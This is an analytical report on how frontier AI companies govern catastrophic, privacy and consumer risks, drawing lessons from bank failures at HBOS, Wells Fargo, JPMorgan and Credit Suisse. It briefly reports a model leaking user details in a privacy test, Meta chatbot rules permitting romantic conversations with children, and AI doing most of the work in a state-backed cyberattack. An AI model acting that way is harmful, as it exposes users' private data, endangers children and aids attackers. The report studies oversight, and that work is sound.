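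Some results in the report fell outside the framework. In a strict test of whether a model shares personal information where it shouldn't, Muse Spark leaked 78 percent of user details in at least one inappropriate setting, while GPT-5.4 leaked 5 percent. Meta pointed out that its assistant did not yet do the kind of work tested. Covering both kinds of risk in one report made this result public, but privacy did not have the same role in the decision as biology.

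#### Product reviews in large numbers

Meta also reviews its products for risks to privacy and to users. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to assess the privacy risks of new products and features before launch. These reviews far outnumber new frontier models.

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta replied that people would still judge new and complex issues. This kind of automation makes sense for a small change to a settings page, but very little sense for a model that might help somebody make a pathogen. If Meta gave one office both kinds of review, it would need a firm rule to keep the rare catastrophic risks out of automated review.

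#### The chatbot rules for children

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out what Meta's chatbots could say on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The standards allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable.

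Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. The company confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day.

The rules came from an ordinary consumer-side process in which several departments reviewed a written standard and accepted it. Reuters reported no evidence that the company failed to protect children because it was too busy with catastrophic risk. Meta's safety framework would not have caught the problem either, because it covers catastrophic risks such as mass death, not flirting with children.

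The case weakens one argument for combining the streams, that having more departments review a decision catches more mistakes. Four kinds of reviewer signed these rules. The public record does not show whether each assumed that another had considered the effect on children, which is the gap Schuett warns about, or whether they all thought the rules defensible. Two of the same departments, legal and policy, now take part in Meta's decisions on catastrophic risk, and their agreement there is limited reassurance unless someone in the group also understands the biology.

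### Microsoft: one program with a special track

Microsoft manages its AI risks together more than the other three companies do. Its Responsible AI Standard applies to all the AI products it develops and covers fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability and safety. The Office of Responsible AI, under the chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, writes the rules and reviews sensitive uses, such as those that could injure people or threaten their rights. Microsoft's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a Responsible AI Council led by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. A board committee that also handles environmental and social policy oversees the program.

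Within this program, Microsoft handles catastrophic risk separately, under the Frontier Governance Framework it published in February 2025. It first checks its most capable models for early signs of three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and advanced autonomy. Models that show such signs get deeper tests and a rating from low to critical. Staff then write a recommendation, and the executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to release the model. They can approve release only if they find that safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

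Microsoft uses one program and the same officers for catastrophic and other risks, but it tests for them separately. A model rated high-risk for biological weapons cannot make up for it with good results on fairness. The arrangement is a sensible compromise if the officers have time for both kinds of risk. Because delegation is allowed, outsiders cannot tell whether a senior executive looks at a given model at all.

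Companies mostly manage copyright risk through lawyers and contracts. Since 2023 Microsoft has promised to defend business customers whom rightsholders sue over the output of its AI products, but only if the customers keep the built-in filters and other safeguards switched on. Engineers who design a filter against harmful content therefore also affect the company's copyright exposure, which gives them and the lawyers a practical reason to talk.

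Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before use. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported a former OpenAI employee's account that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model, then acknowledged that some had, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Even when a safety body has clear authority over releases, a small trial can go unreviewed if product staff don't consider it a release.

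### The four companies compared

| Company | Who decides on catastrophic risk | Who handles legal and consumer risk | Where the two meet before a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust approve in one special case | Not named in the policy; usage rules and separate compliance documents | Apparently only at the chief executive |
| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum approves models; an unnamed "governance function" accepts the remaining risk | Legal and compliance reviews; separate reviews of products | Probably at the forum, then again when a product launches |
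| Meta | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Legal, policy, risk and compliance teams; product risk reviews | Coordination during development, then joint sign-off |
| Microsoft | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Office of Responsible AI; lawyers for copyright | Inside one responsible-AI program |

The structures at Anthropic, Google and Meta may soon change because of their commitments under the White House accord.

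### How outside assessors score them

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, grades the companies regularly. Its 2025 comparison of risk governance set their safety frameworks beside the EU Code under six headings:

- **Decision making:** who decides whether to go ahead, and on what basis.
- **Advisory and challenge:** who supports and monitors risk management.
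- **Audit:** who checks that the process is adequate.
- **Oversight:** which independent body supervises it.
- **Culture:** whether staff can raise concerns without retaliation.
- **Transparency:** what the company tells authorities and the public.

Anthropic had measures under each heading, including a named officer and anonymous reporting channels. Google DeepMind named its councils, but its framework did not mention internal reporting or protection against retaliation, and listed auditing only as an example of a safeguard. Meta's framework had no audit function. The Future of Life Institute did not cover Microsoft.

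All three companies have since replaced the frameworks it examined, so the comparison is partly out of date. The newest grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July. Anthropic earned the highest overall grade and led five of the six areas. Reviewers credited its transparency, established framework, technical research and governance. OpenAI led the other area, risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The new framework Meta released three months before the index may have helped it rise, but so may xAI's fall.

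*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) used a stricter scale and included Microsoft. It rated twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Risk governance was one of the four groups of criteria. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent overall, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 percent.

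The scores are useful for comparing safeguards on paper, but they don't help us judge whether combining the streams is wise, because none of the Institute's six governance headings covers whether copyright, consumer and safety staff share an office or a budget. Anthropic's high grades fit the case for separation, but its dedicated officer, unusual Trust or longer history of publishing its methods could also explain them.

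### What public documents cannot reveal

Google does not publish the membership of its Launch Review forum, and Microsoft does not list the people its executives delegate to. None of the four companies appears to publish how often decision-makers overruled their safety staff, or how many releases they delayed because of a warning. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot distinguish a committee that approves everything from one that rarely needs to object.

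There is also no public figure for how many hours senior reviewers spent on biological or cyber risk before a release, and how many on copyright, privacy and marketing claims. Outsiders need that figure most to judge whether work on some risks crowds out work on others. Meta describes regular coordination, which could mean anything from serious argument among specialists to a few messages in a shared channel.

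Companies can also depart from their written procedures, as happened in the Bing trial. The public learned of that departure from a former employee. As a partial remedy, Anthropic has promised an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures. The reviewers will not judge whether its decisions were right.

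## Three lines of defense at Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and Credit Suisse

Outsiders know little about what safety staff at AI companies warned of and who overruled them. Banks are much better documented, because investigators read emails and interview staff after a large failure. Many banks also use the three lines model of business managers, a risk and compliance function, and internal audit.

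A bank's controls can fail for at least three reasons. The bank may split duties between units so that nobody sees the whole danger. Risk staff may see the danger but lack the authority or independence to stop it. Or they may lack the expertise to recognize it. Managing all of an AI company's legal obligations together would mainly help with split duties, while supporters of managing catastrophic risk separately worry more about authority and expertise.

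### The British commission and HBOS

*Changing banking for good* (2013), the report of the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, concluded that the three lines of defense, which regulators had encouraged, appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in many banks. Parliament had appointed the commission, drawn from both houses, after the financial crisis and a run of scandals. The report found that responsibilities had blurred, that officers in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money, and that much of the work had turned into box-ticking.

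Two months earlier, the commission had published its findings on the failed bank HBOS, which Lloyds and the British taxpayer rescued in the crisis. HBOS's corporate division lost about 25 billion pounds on its loans from 2008 to 2011, a fifth of its loan book, according to UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013). The bank lost another 14.5 billion on lending in Australia and Ireland, and 7.2 billion in its treasury division.

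All three causes were present at HBOS. The bank had a federal structure, and each division's own executives dominated the assessment of its credit risks. The central risk function had low status. The commission, quoted in Bright Law's *Case study*, added that successive heads of group risk lacked experience in the job and knew that their hopes of promotion were elsewhere in the bank. They therefore had a reason not to antagonize divisions they might later work for. The commission called these weaknesses "a matter of design, not accident" and held the chairman and two chief executives responsible.

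But better risk staff might not have saved HBOS. The board had chosen rapid growth in risky lending, and the commission found that the top managers had too little banking expertise to understand some of the risks. A strong risk director would have had to persuade the people who set that strategy.

The commission wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board. Accountancy Age's *Auditors acted as “cheerleaders” for questionable bank reporting* reports that it also proposed requiring a bank to get its non-executive directors' agreement before dismissing or punishing the head of internal audit. The commission also wanted banks to assign each key responsibility to one named senior person. Executives had been escaping blame by claiming that everybody had taken part in a decision, a tactic the commission called "the Murder on the Orient Express defence".

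### Wells Fargo: risk officers who worked for the business

Wells Fargo employees opened accounts for customers who had not asked for them. The bank's retail arm, the Community Bank, set sales targets that its own leaders expected only half the regions to meet. It ranked staff against the targets and sometimes fired those who fell short. By 2012 customers were putting money into fewer than 80 percent of new checking and savings accounts, down from about 90 percent in 2005, a sign that many people did not want them.

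The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which a committee of four independent directors produced with an outside law firm after 100 interviews. The directors identified the sales targets and the pressure to meet them as the root cause. They attributed the control functions' failure to deal with the problem in large part to how the bank had organized those functions.

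Wells Fargo's motto, "run it like you own it", applied to risk management as well as sales. Each business had a group risk officer who reported to the head of that business and had only a secondary, "dotted-line" link to the central risk department. In the Community Bank, risk officer Claudia Russ Anderson worked for Carrie Tolstedt, who was responsible for the sales targets. The directors found that both women withheld information about the number of firings from the board.

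The bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could not order a business to change anything, and the directors described him as confined to trying to "cajole and persuade". He worried about sales pressure as early as 2012 and asked the Community Bank to explain itself to the bank's risk committee of senior managers. He recalled that the presentation was full of jargon and dismissive of some of his questions. When a regional manager raised the same concerns with Loughlin, Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him. Loughlin wrote in his 2013 self-review that he "should have pushed harder".

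#### Each department saw a piece

Splitting duties among departments also mattered, because nobody put the cases together. Personnel staff handled firings and complaints about pressure, employment lawyers handled individual lawsuits, and investigators handled cases of cheating. The central operational risk officer knew that the Community Bank was firing about 1,000 people a year over sales practices, but she thought this number was low for so large a business. She regarded sales practices as a matter for the businesses, lawyers, personnel staff and auditors.

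As early as August 2004, Wells Fargo's investigations group reported that staff felt they could not meet their sales targets without gaming the system, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the targets. The report went to the chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer, among others. The directors found no evidence that anybody took it further.

Internal audit, the third line, did little better. In 2012 it approved the pay plans for branch staff after reading mainly the plan documents and interviewing no bankers. In December 2013 it rated the process for detecting sales violations "Effective" because the bank was finding and firing offenders. Auditors told the investigators that finding the root cause was the business's job.

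#### What reached the board

The board and its committees first heard of sales practices as a notable risk in February 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had written about them. The figures still came late:

- **May 2015:** The board's risk committee had asked for the total number of firings. Managers told it about 230 people.
- **May 2016:** The audit committee received accurate totals for two years, 1,327 in 2014 and 960 in 2015.
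- **September 2016:** The board learned from the bank's settlements with the authorities that it had fired about 5,300 people since January 2011.

Before 2014, the board regularly received lists of the bank's largest risks, typically 20 to 40, which never included sales practices. The audit committee's papers mentioned sales cheating, but in long quarterly packages that focused on duties such as preventing money laundering, and they grouped it with embezzlement and expense fraud. The common list of risks did not prevent this kind of crowding out. Here, though, the neglected risk was harm to customers rather than a catastrophe, and one cause was that the sums looked too small to affect the accounts.

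The directors blamed split duties and weak authority about equally, and said little about poor expertise. They concluded that a strong central risk function works best, and the bank moved 4,100 risk employees from the businesses to the central department in 2016. One weakness in this conclusion is that, before the scandal, management had credited the decentralized structure with helping the bank through the 2008 crisis relatively unscathed. The same structure may have worked for one kind of risk and failed for another.

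The directors were also judging their own board. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that they had largely ignored the board's part in the scandal. They did admit three shortcomings, including the board's failure to centralize risk management sooner and to demand more concrete plans. A later report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee found that the bank had failed to adopt even the most common industry risk management practices.

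For AI companies, the closest parallel is a safety team inside the group that builds or sells the models. The head of such a team may see problems first, as Russ Anderson was well placed to do, but someone with an interest in the product decides how much gets reported upward. The parallel is less informative about copyright and consumer duties. If anything, the Wells Fargo case supports sharing information across these areas, since the bank's lawyers, personnel staff and investigators together had enough evidence to understand the problem years before the board did.

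### JPMorgan Chase: a limit, a breach and a new model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about 6.2 billion dollars on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The traders who took the positions worked in London for the Chief Investment Office, a unit that invested the bank's spare deposits. Other traders noticed how large the positions were and nicknamed one of the men the "London Whale".

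A task force of JPMorgan's own managers reported on the case in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations followed in March. The bank had all three lines of defense: traders and their managers, risk officers with limits to enforce, and an internal audit department.

The portfolio was supposed to protect the bank in a credit crisis. In early 2012 its managers wanted to reduce its risk, but selling would have been expensive, so the traders bought offsetting positions. The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. Senate investigators found that the unit broke its limits on five measures of risk more than 330 times in the first four months of the year.

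One of those measures was value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose on all but the worst few days. In January the unit's trades pushed the whole bank over its limit. Senior managers approved a temporary increase, and at the end of the month the unit switched to a new model it had been developing. Its value at risk fell overnight from 132 million dollars to 66 million, although its positions were no safer.

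The new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet mistakenly divided the difference between the old and new rates by their sum instead of their average, which halved every result. For a rise from 2 percent to 3 percent, it would give 20 percent (1 divided by 5) instead of 40 percent (1 divided by 2.5).

The model's developer had never built a value-at-risk model before, and worked closely with the traders whose risk it would measure. The bank's separate model review group approved the model after limited testing and under some pressure to be quick. A different risk measure gave a much better warning, showing in the first months of 2012 a possible loss of more than 6 billion dollars over a year, but staff in the unit dismissed the result as wrong. Internal audit criticized the unit's controls on 30 March, when the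 portfolio was already near its largest size.

#### Which cause did the investigators blame?

JPMorgan's task force put most weight on poor judgment by the traders' managers and on weak risk staffing. The Chief Investment Office's risk team had too few people, some of its senior members lacked the necessary skills, and its risk committee met only three times in 2011. The unit did not get its own chief risk officer until January 2012, and he had little risk management experience. The task force also found that the risk limits were too general because they applied to the whole unit and not to this portfolio.

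The Senate investigators paid more attention to authority and honesty. They described managers who raised risk limits, disputed the risk measures or ignored breaches, and traders who understated their losses. The difference in emphasis is unsurprising, because managers wrote the other report.

The division of duties played a smaller part. The central risk department knew about many of the breaches, and the people who could have ordered the traders to stop worked for the same bank and received the same reports. But the unit had grown into a large trader of complicated products while the bank still supervised it as a place to keep spare cash. An AI company's controls could fall behind its risks in the same way if its models improve faster than its review process.

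The JPMorgan case shows how a limit can fail while it is still in force. The people bound by a limit may question how the risk is measured, and sometimes a new measurement is better. JPMorgan's staff had honest reasons to think that the old risk model overstated the risk. An AI company whose model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold could likewise find fault with the test, which may well be imperfect. The company can protect the threshold by keeping the old test in force until people who do not build the models have approved the new one.

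### Credit Suisse: limits that nobody enforced

On 26 March 2021, Archegos Capital Management, the private investment firm of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, defaulted on its debts to several banks. The Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, more than 340 times the $16 million it had earned from Archegos in 2020.

Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), based on an investigation by a committee of directors and an outside law firm, found no fraud by the bank's staff and no lack of controls. The bank's systems had been detecting the danger for about a year.

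Archegos bet on shares through swaps, contracts that paid it the gains on a share and charged it the losses. Credit Suisse held a deposit, called initial margin, in case Archegos could not pay. In 2019 the bank agreed to cut the deposit on new swaps from about 20 percent on average to 7.5 percent. The deposit also stayed fixed in dollars when a position grew. A $100 million position would need a deposit of $7.5 million. If the shares doubled, that deposit would be 3.75 percent of the $200 million position. A 10 percent fall would then cost the client $20 million, and if the client could not pay, the bank would bear most of the loss.

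#### What the risk function saw

Unlike Wells Fargo, Credit Suisse had a risk department independent of the business. This department, Credit Risk Management, set two limits for Archegos. The potential exposure limit capped the bank's estimated loss from an Archegos default in all but the most unlikely conditions, and the other limit capped the loss in a simulated market crash.

| Date | What the bank knew | What it did |
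|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure is more than ten times its 20-million-dollar limit | Business staff say they are comfortable with the deposit |
| July 2020 | Crash loss of 828 million dollars, against a limit of 250 million | Staff discuss a new deposit system and do not introduce it |
| September 2020 | Archegos remains far over both limits | The risk department agrees to test it against a milder market fall; a senior committee sets no deadline |
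| February 2021 | Archegos's credit rating has just fallen | The bank raises the limits to 50 million and 500 million |
| March 2021 | Archegos's positions total about 20 billion dollars, four times those of the next largest client | The committee asks for 250 million more if Archegos does not agree to a new system |

In February, engineers calculated that the bank's usual rules would require another 3 billion dollars from Archegos. In the bank's last request, business staff proposed terms that would have required about 1.3 billion, because they thought Archegos would reject more. Archegos ignored the proposal. Between 11 and 19 March, while waiting for an answer, the bank paid Archegos 2.4 billion dollars in gains, with the approval of both the business and the risk department. The bank's chief risk officer recalled first hearing of Archegos two days before the default.

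#### Why the risk department gave way

Junior staff had raised concerns. In 2020 the analyst responsible for Archegos complained that a salesman was running the business's own risk team and that everyone he trusted to "have a backbone" had left. After the team's previous head died unexpectedly, the bank had in fact given the job to a man who had sold services to Archegos for years.

Senior risk managers did not support their juniors with any urgency. They repeated the business's arguments, including that a sudden demand for money might damage the client relationship. They also doubted the bank's figures for potential exposure, which staff had stopped trusting after the calculation method changed in January 2020. As at JPMorgan, managers used a dispute about a measure as a reason to ignore the results.

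The other large problem was expertise and staffing. The Credit Suisse investigators described a business that had replaced experienced people with junior ones and given each analyst more and more clients. Some senior staff said they had too many roles and received too many reports to absorb the information. This is close to the crowding out that supporters of separation fear, though the reports were mostly about other clients and other business, and the investigators did not say how much of the load came from compliance work. The bank also had a group that specialized in this kind of risk, but nobody asked it for help.

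Duties were also badly divided. The business had two co-heads, one in New York and one in London, and each believed that the other, or someone else, was responsible for the American swaps. The committee that discussed Archegos invited neither of them. The investigators blamed all of this, but most of all a failure to act on "conspicuous" information.

Credit Suisse's handling of Archegos also shows how separate streams can fail to share relevant findings. Hwang's earlier firm had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012, and Credit Suisse carried out reputational reviews of Archegos in 2015, after compliance staff pressed for one, and in 2018. Both times, the bank approved the client without conditions after little examination. A client with a record of dishonesty should probably have faced stricter credit limits, but the staff who knew about the guilty plea were not the staff who set the limits.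 A rule requiring the first group to pass its findings to the second would have taken little effort.

### What the four cases have in common

| Bank | Duties split between units | Weak authority or independence | Poor expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS | Blamed: divisions judged their own credit risks | Blamed: group risk had low status | Blamed: in risk and in top management |
| Wells Fargo | Blamed: departments never combined their evidence | Blamed: risk officers reported to the business | Barely mentioned |
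| JPMorgan Chase | Minor: limits did not fit the portfolio | Blamed, especially by the Senate | Blamed, especially by the bank |
| Credit Suisse | Blamed: nobody took responsibility for the swaps | Blamed: an independent department deferred to the business | Blamed: inexperience and thin staffing |

The only cause that investigators stressed at all four banks was the weak authority of risk staff, which took different forms. At Wells Fargo, it was largely due to the reporting lines. At Credit Suisse, the reporting lines were sound, but the risk department still adopted the outlook of the people it was supposed to restrain. A company can therefore give its safety staff a separate department and the power to set limits, and they may still give way when a limit becomes expensive.

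A lack of expertise was also a cause in three of the four cases, and it is a stronger argument for separate specialists than the need for independence is. A general compliance officer could have seen that Archegos was over its limit, but it took a specialist to see that its hedges, mostly on market indexes, would not protect the bank if a few shares collapsed. Biological and cyber risks probably require that kind of knowledge even more.

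None of the four cases tests the separation of catastrophic risk from copyright or consumer protection. Three were financial losses and one was a harm to customers, and no investigator asked whether work on one kind of risk had displaced work on the other. Investigations of failures also don't show how often the same arrangements work. At HBOS and Wells Fargo, the investigators blamed the strategy or sales targets set by the banks' leaders more than how the risk staff were organized.

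### Does the three lines model reduce risk?

Companies have widely adopted the model. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75 percent of respondents said their organization followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 audit heads in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the share was 88 percent overall and 96 percent among financial institutions.

The three lines model is so widely used that scandals at banks with three lines are weak evidence against it. Suppose that 960 of 1,000 banks use the model, and that 1 percent of them fail, compared with 2 percent of the other 40. Banks using the model would fail half as often as the others but still account for about nine in ten failures. Schuett makes a similar point more cautiously, noting that the banks may have implemented the model badly.

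In 2022 he found no good study of whether the model reduces risk. One study he did find, of the 500 largest companies in Denmark, linked closer adherence to the first two lines with better financial performance. Another surveyed 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany and found that managers of audited business units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The survey measured perceptions rather than actual reductions in harm, and neither study looked at rare disasters.

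Nobody appears to have published a better test since. *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from the financial markets standards body FMSB, reviews practice at financial firms and lists possible problems with the model and ways to fix them. The problems include siloed knowledge, disputed accountability, too much duplication and doubts about expertise, similar to those at the four banks. The review helps a firm find weaknesses in its own system, but it doesn't compare firms that use the model with firms that don't.

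Schuett suggests the evidence is so thin because researchers can't randomly assign companies to have a risk department, and because every company adapts the model, so two firms with "three lines" may have little in common. He also reports several criticisms from the literature. Managers in the first line often earn more by taking risks than by avoiding them. The second line may not realize that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. The quality of internal audit depends on the individual auditors. Having several layers of checks can also encourage each layer to rely on the others.

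That last criticism fits Wells Fargo well. Auditors there were reassured by the retail business's own monitoring of sales, the operational risk officer relied on the risk officers in the businesses, and an auditor who received a worrying email in 2012 assumed that its author was following it up. Some writers have proposed a fourth line of regulators and outside auditors, but this would have added another party that could rely on the others. *The failure of HBOS plc*, a review by the FCA and PRA, found that the British regulator they replaced had trusted firms' control functions too much.

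### Bringing the model to AI companies

Three proposals would adapt the three lines of defense model to companies that build advanced AI. They share most of their structure but differ in which line they develop most fully. One way to judge them is to ask whether each would have changed what happened at the banks.

#### Schuett: one person accountable for each line

Schuett assigns the first line to the people who run AI research and products. At a research laboratory, responsibility would run from the lead researcher of each project up to the executive in charge of research or technology. The second line would consist mainly of the risk team and the legal and compliance team. A chief risk officer would be the single person accountable for the risk management process and would have direct access to the board's risk committee. Internal audit would form the third line, and its tasks would include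 checking whether the company had set up the three lines properly.

This does much to solve the problem of split duties. Under such a system, someone at Wells Fargo would have been responsible for connecting the firings, lawsuits and complaints, and someone at Credit Suisse would have been responsible for the American swaps. A single chief risk officer over legal, compliance and AI risks is also close to the combined office that supporters of integration want.

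A reporting line to the board lets a risk officer pass on information, but it does less to give the officer authority. Wells Fargo's chief risk officer could take matters to the board and did so in 2014. The board heard that managers were dealing with the problem, and the firings continued for two more years. A risk officer who can't stop a product still depends on somebody else to act. The proposal would need a further rule on what a risk officer may halt, and for how long, without the chief executive's consent.

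Finding expertise for the second line is the hardest part. Schuett observes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could in theory serve there, but rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk, and he suggests that companies should arguably avoid giving them that role. He made this argument in 2022, when few companies had a formal safety framework. The experience of JPMorgan and Credit Suisse suggests the opposite, because their second lines had too few specialists to win arguments about measurements with the people who made them. At an AI company, most of those specialists work in the safety teams. Schuett would let the second line draw on technical experts, but this helps only if the experts have time and managers consult them, which Credit Suisse's managers did not do.

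#### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience: governance inside the safety framework

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2025 that companies should write risk governance into their safety frameworks, using the three lines of defense. Each framework would name the owners of each risk, the function that advises and challenges them, the auditors, and the board committee that oversees them all. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice now commit to much the same under Commitment 8.

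Describing governance in a public document lets outsiders spot weaknesses, an advantage none of the banks had. If Wells Fargo had published such a document, outsiders could have seen that the risk officer for its retail business reported to the head of that business, and investors or regulators might have objected earlier. Because the document would cover only the safety framework, catastrophic risk would be managed separately, though the same chief risk officer could also handle other duties.

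A framework would not show how the people working under it behave. Credit Suisse would have passed on paper, because its documents would have described an independent risk department, two kinds of limit, and a committee of senior managers that met to discuss dangerous clients. A framework would help in such a case only if it also committed the company to publishing information about its conduct, such as how many times it exceeded a threshold and how long it took to respond.

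#### Gomez and colleagues: what internal auditors should examine

The third line is the subject of *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, which Francesca Gomez and colleagues published in December 2025. They distinguish three levels of audit:

- **Model:** Do the tests for dangerous abilities give accurate results, and do the safeguards work under attack?
- **System:** Would the company's monitoring, access controls and incident response detect and contain a problem in practice?
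- **Governance:** Do the right people make the decisions, with the right information?

Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid the longest, but they can miss failures at the levels below. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit-reporting company. In 2017 it had a risk register and written rules for incidents, but it left a known security flaw open and hackers stole its data. They recommend auditing all three levels. They favor a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then restrict its most sensitive information to a few employees.

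This would probably have improved the audits at Wells Fargo. Auditors there judged the pay plans largely from documents, while Gomez and colleagues want auditors to have access to staff interviews, incident records and internal test results. At JPMorgan, a model-level audit should have found the faulty spreadsheet if the auditors had enough mathematical skill.

Timing would have been a problem. Annual audits are standard for high-risk areas, but Gomez and colleagues doubt that this is enough for frontier AI. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its models. In November it described a state-backed campaign in which AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, so an audit plan from the summer could have been out of date by winter. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest unscheduled reviews after a shock, which take six to eight weeks.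 At JPMorgan, a review that began when the bank first broke its limit in mid-January would have finished in March, when the traders had already built up most of the positions. It might have reduced the loss, but only if managers had frozen trading during the review.

Managers at Credit Suisse would have learned little new from even a perfect audit. The bank's internal auditors had recently reviewed the collapse of another client, Malachite, which cost the bank $214 million, and the bank had drawn up a list of lessons. Several applied to Archegos, including that deposits were too low and that staff had overlooked broken limits. The bank had also created its committee on dangerous clients in response.

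#### Outside auditors

Internal auditors also depend on their employer for their careers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information examine whole companies, including how they make safety decisions. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the best that AI companies now have, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, they could rule out any serious deception by the company.

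The difference matters because Wells Fargo's managers gave its board a misleading figure for firings. An auditor who relied mostly on managers' statements could have repeated that figure in good faith, while one with access to personnel records could have counted the firings. A familiar weakness of the proposal is that the company usually pays its auditor, and Brundage and colleagues want researchers to explore other ways of paying.

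Their audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as chatbot addiction and encouragement of self-harm. It would examine some consumer harms together with catastrophic risks but leave out copyright. That boundary seems reasonable, because assessing both kinds of harm takes the same experts and much the same evidence about a model's behavior, and few of those experts could help in a dispute about licenses.

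#### Limits that take effect by themselves

The proposals mostly help a company know more about its risks. Three of the four banks already had staff who knew that something was badly wrong, but the banks did not act on the warnings when that meant giving up revenue. Credit Suisse responded by setting strict time limits for correcting a breach, so that a client could not stay over its limit while the bank negotiated.

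An AI company can do the same by deciding in advance what stops when a model crosses a threshold, who may lift the restriction, and the deadline for fixing the problem. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 worked roughly this way, but its chief executive still decided when the safeguards were good enough. Credit Suisse's limits also looked firm until an important client exceeded them. Such a rule would be more reliable if a board committee had to consent before anyone loosened it or replaced the test behind it.

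Pay matters as well. The British commission wanted banks to defer much of their senior staff's pay, in many cases for up to ten years, and to cancel it after misconduct or losses. Wells Fargo dropped its sales targets because its directors concluded that nothing else would solve the problem. At an AI company, the equivalent of a sales target might be a bonus or promotion that depends on a launch date. Reorganizing the second and third lines would not remove that incentive, whether their staff handled catastrophic risk alone or together with copyright and consumer complaints.

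## What studies of enterprise risk management found

Finance researchers have looked beyond individual bank failures and compared dozens or hundreds of insurers and banks. Many study enterprise risk management (ERM), the closest parallel in this research to managing catastrophic risk together with copyright and consumer obligations.

### Are insurers with ERM worth more?

*Evidence of the Value of Enterprise Risk Management*, by Hoyt and Liebenberg (2015), summarizes a study they first published in 2011. They followed 117 listed American insurers from 1998 to 2005, searched filings, annual reports and news stories for signs of an ERM program, and found 23 insurers that had adopted one. They measured value with Tobin's Q, which compares the market value of a company's assets with the cost of replacing them.

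In a simple comparison, Hoyt and Liebenberg found that insurers with ERM were worth about 4 percent more than those without it. The estimate rose to as much as 20 percent when they controlled for size, debt, profitability and other differences, and for the fact that some insurers are more likely than others to adopt ERM.

That jump is a reason for caution. The median adopter had about twelve times the assets of the median insurer without a program, and only 60 of the 687 yearly observations came from adopters. The larger figure therefore depends heavily on a statistical model to separate the effect of ERM from other characteristics of large insurers.

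*Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?* (McShane, Nair and Rustambekov, 2010) used a finer measure, Standard & Poor's ratings of insurers' risk management on five levels from weak to excellent. Of the rated insurers, 82 were listed companies. The paper treated the lower three levels as increasingly good versions of traditional risk management, in which separate departments handle separate risks. It counted only insurers at the top two levels as practicing ERM, because only they coordinated their risks well enough.

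Insurers' value rose from the lowest rating level to the third, but no further. An insurer that controlled its risks well in separate departments was worth about as much as one that coordinated them. Some of the premium that Hoyt and Liebenberg found may therefore come from competent risk management rather than coordination, because they compared adopters with all other insurers, including badly run ones. The ratings date from April 2008 and the values from the end of that year, when good risk management should have helped. But only 19 insurers were in the top two levels, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

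Later work mostly favors ERM, though a few researchers have found no gain or even a loss. *The Valuation Implications of Enterprise Risk Management Maturity* used another five-point scale, with data from 2006 to 2011, and linked mature programs to a company value about 25 percent higher. Top executives' engagement mattered most. Hoyt and Liebenberg also describe a 2014 study, coauthored by Hoyt, in which insurers' share prices became steadier after they adopted ERM, and the effect grew over time.

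#### Why the benefit may not carry over

One reason to expect ERM to raise a company's value is that some risks offset each other. McShane and colleagues give the example of an insurer that sells both life insurance and annuities, which pay customers an income until they die. If customers live longer than expected, the insurer pays more on the annuities but saves on the life insurance. It needs to buy protection only against the difference, and would buy too much if it managed the two risks separately.

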